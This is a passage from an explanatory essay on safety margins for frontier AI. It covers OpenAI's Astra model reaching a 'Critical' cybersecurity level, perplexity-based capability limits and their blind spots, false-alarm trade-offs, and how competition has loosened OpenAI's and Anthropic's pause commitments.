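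OpenAI's experience with its Astra model shows how little warning a test may give. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, reported that the company had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out Astra being at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. That conclusion was based on results from the previous few days. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level.

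The rule about thresholds that OpenAI can't rule out therefore gave it 25 days' notice before confirmation. This was useful, but 25 days is a short time to design new safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The existing version called for OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August the company paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls, though it had not yet confirmed the level.

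Astra doesn't count as a forecasting miss for OpenAI, because the company's framework gave no date or probability for reaching the Critical level. But the case shows why measuring a model's ability can't replace preparing early. A pause can make up for a late measurement if the developer is willing to stop and the model hasn't already caused harm during testing or internal use.

### Limits on capability

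In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit. The limits could rise as people became more capable and more confident in the safeguards. OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but hasn't specified the threshold or what a developer must do to pass it.

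OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model reaches a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). It is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each successive piece of text. A model that gave every correct piece a 10% probability would have a perplexity of 10. Calculating perplexity takes little compute, so developers can track it throughout training and might see a limit approaching without building a new test for each danger.

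However, perplexity could miss a dangerous gain in ability. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. This can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a developer near a perplexity limit could keep improving its model this way.

This weakness affects how large a margin should be. A perplexity limit removes the need to forecast a date, but somebody must still estimate which perplexity corresponds to a dangerous ability. If new training methods change that relationship, a limit that was cautious one year could no longer be cautious the next. Adding other tests would help if a warning from any one of them were enough to trigger the safety check.

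### The case against large margins

Large margins can delay benefits, including safety benefits. OpenAI argues that models with advanced hacking skills should help defenders find flaws before attackers do, so holding one back may leave systems exposed. The safeguards also require more computing power. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring increases its use by about 20%.

A developer can avoid some of these delays by releasing a model to vetted users first, which the EU Code lists as a possible safeguard. Defenders could then start fixing flaws while the developer finished the protections for general release. The objection is also weaker against starting work on safeguards early, which takes money and staff but doesn't require delaying a release. It applies most to lower triggers, because they bring restrictions forward. How low to set the triggers depends on how the harm from restricting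 a model too early compares with the harm from restricting it too late.

Lower triggers also produce false alarms, and people may stop taking the alarms seriously. If a test's errors follow a normal distribution and the developer sets the trigger 1.645 standard deviations below the threshold, the test will catch 95% of models that are exactly at the threshold. But a model whose true ability is one standard deviation below the threshold will also set off the alarm 74% of the time.

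Developers could protect their credibility by saying in advance how often they expect to be early. If a company prepares by the 5th-percentile date of a well-calibrated forecast, the capability should arrive after that date 19 times out of 20. People who know this have less reason to treat early preparation as a mistake. Distinguishing a suspicion from a finding also helps, as OpenAI did with Astra in August and September. If developers published their later conclusions about each precautionary decision, outsiders could count the false alarms and see whether the margin was too large.

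Concern about competition has changed company policy more than any other objection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic had originally promised to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. In the 2026 version, Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. That version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

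OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. If a rival releases a model with comparable dangers and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions limit a race to the bottom but don't prevent one, because each developer could still relax its safeguards whenever the least careful one did.

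Shared rules are the most direct answer to this objection, since a margin that applies to everyone puts no one at a disadvantage. The EU Code provides this only in part, because signing is voluntary and signatories choose their own margins. OpenAI's November proposal would go further if competitors agreed to it and somebody could check that they complied.

Developers can also make promises that depend on what others do. Anthropic says that if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it has a strong safety argument. That requires forecasting rivals' progress, which is probably at least as uncertain as forecasting its own. Uncertainty about rivals also weakens the duty to delay, whereas a safety margin is supposed to grow with uncertainty. Anthropic could instead promise to delay unless it had evidence that a rival was close,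 but it would then risk losing its lead to a competitor it hadn't noticed.
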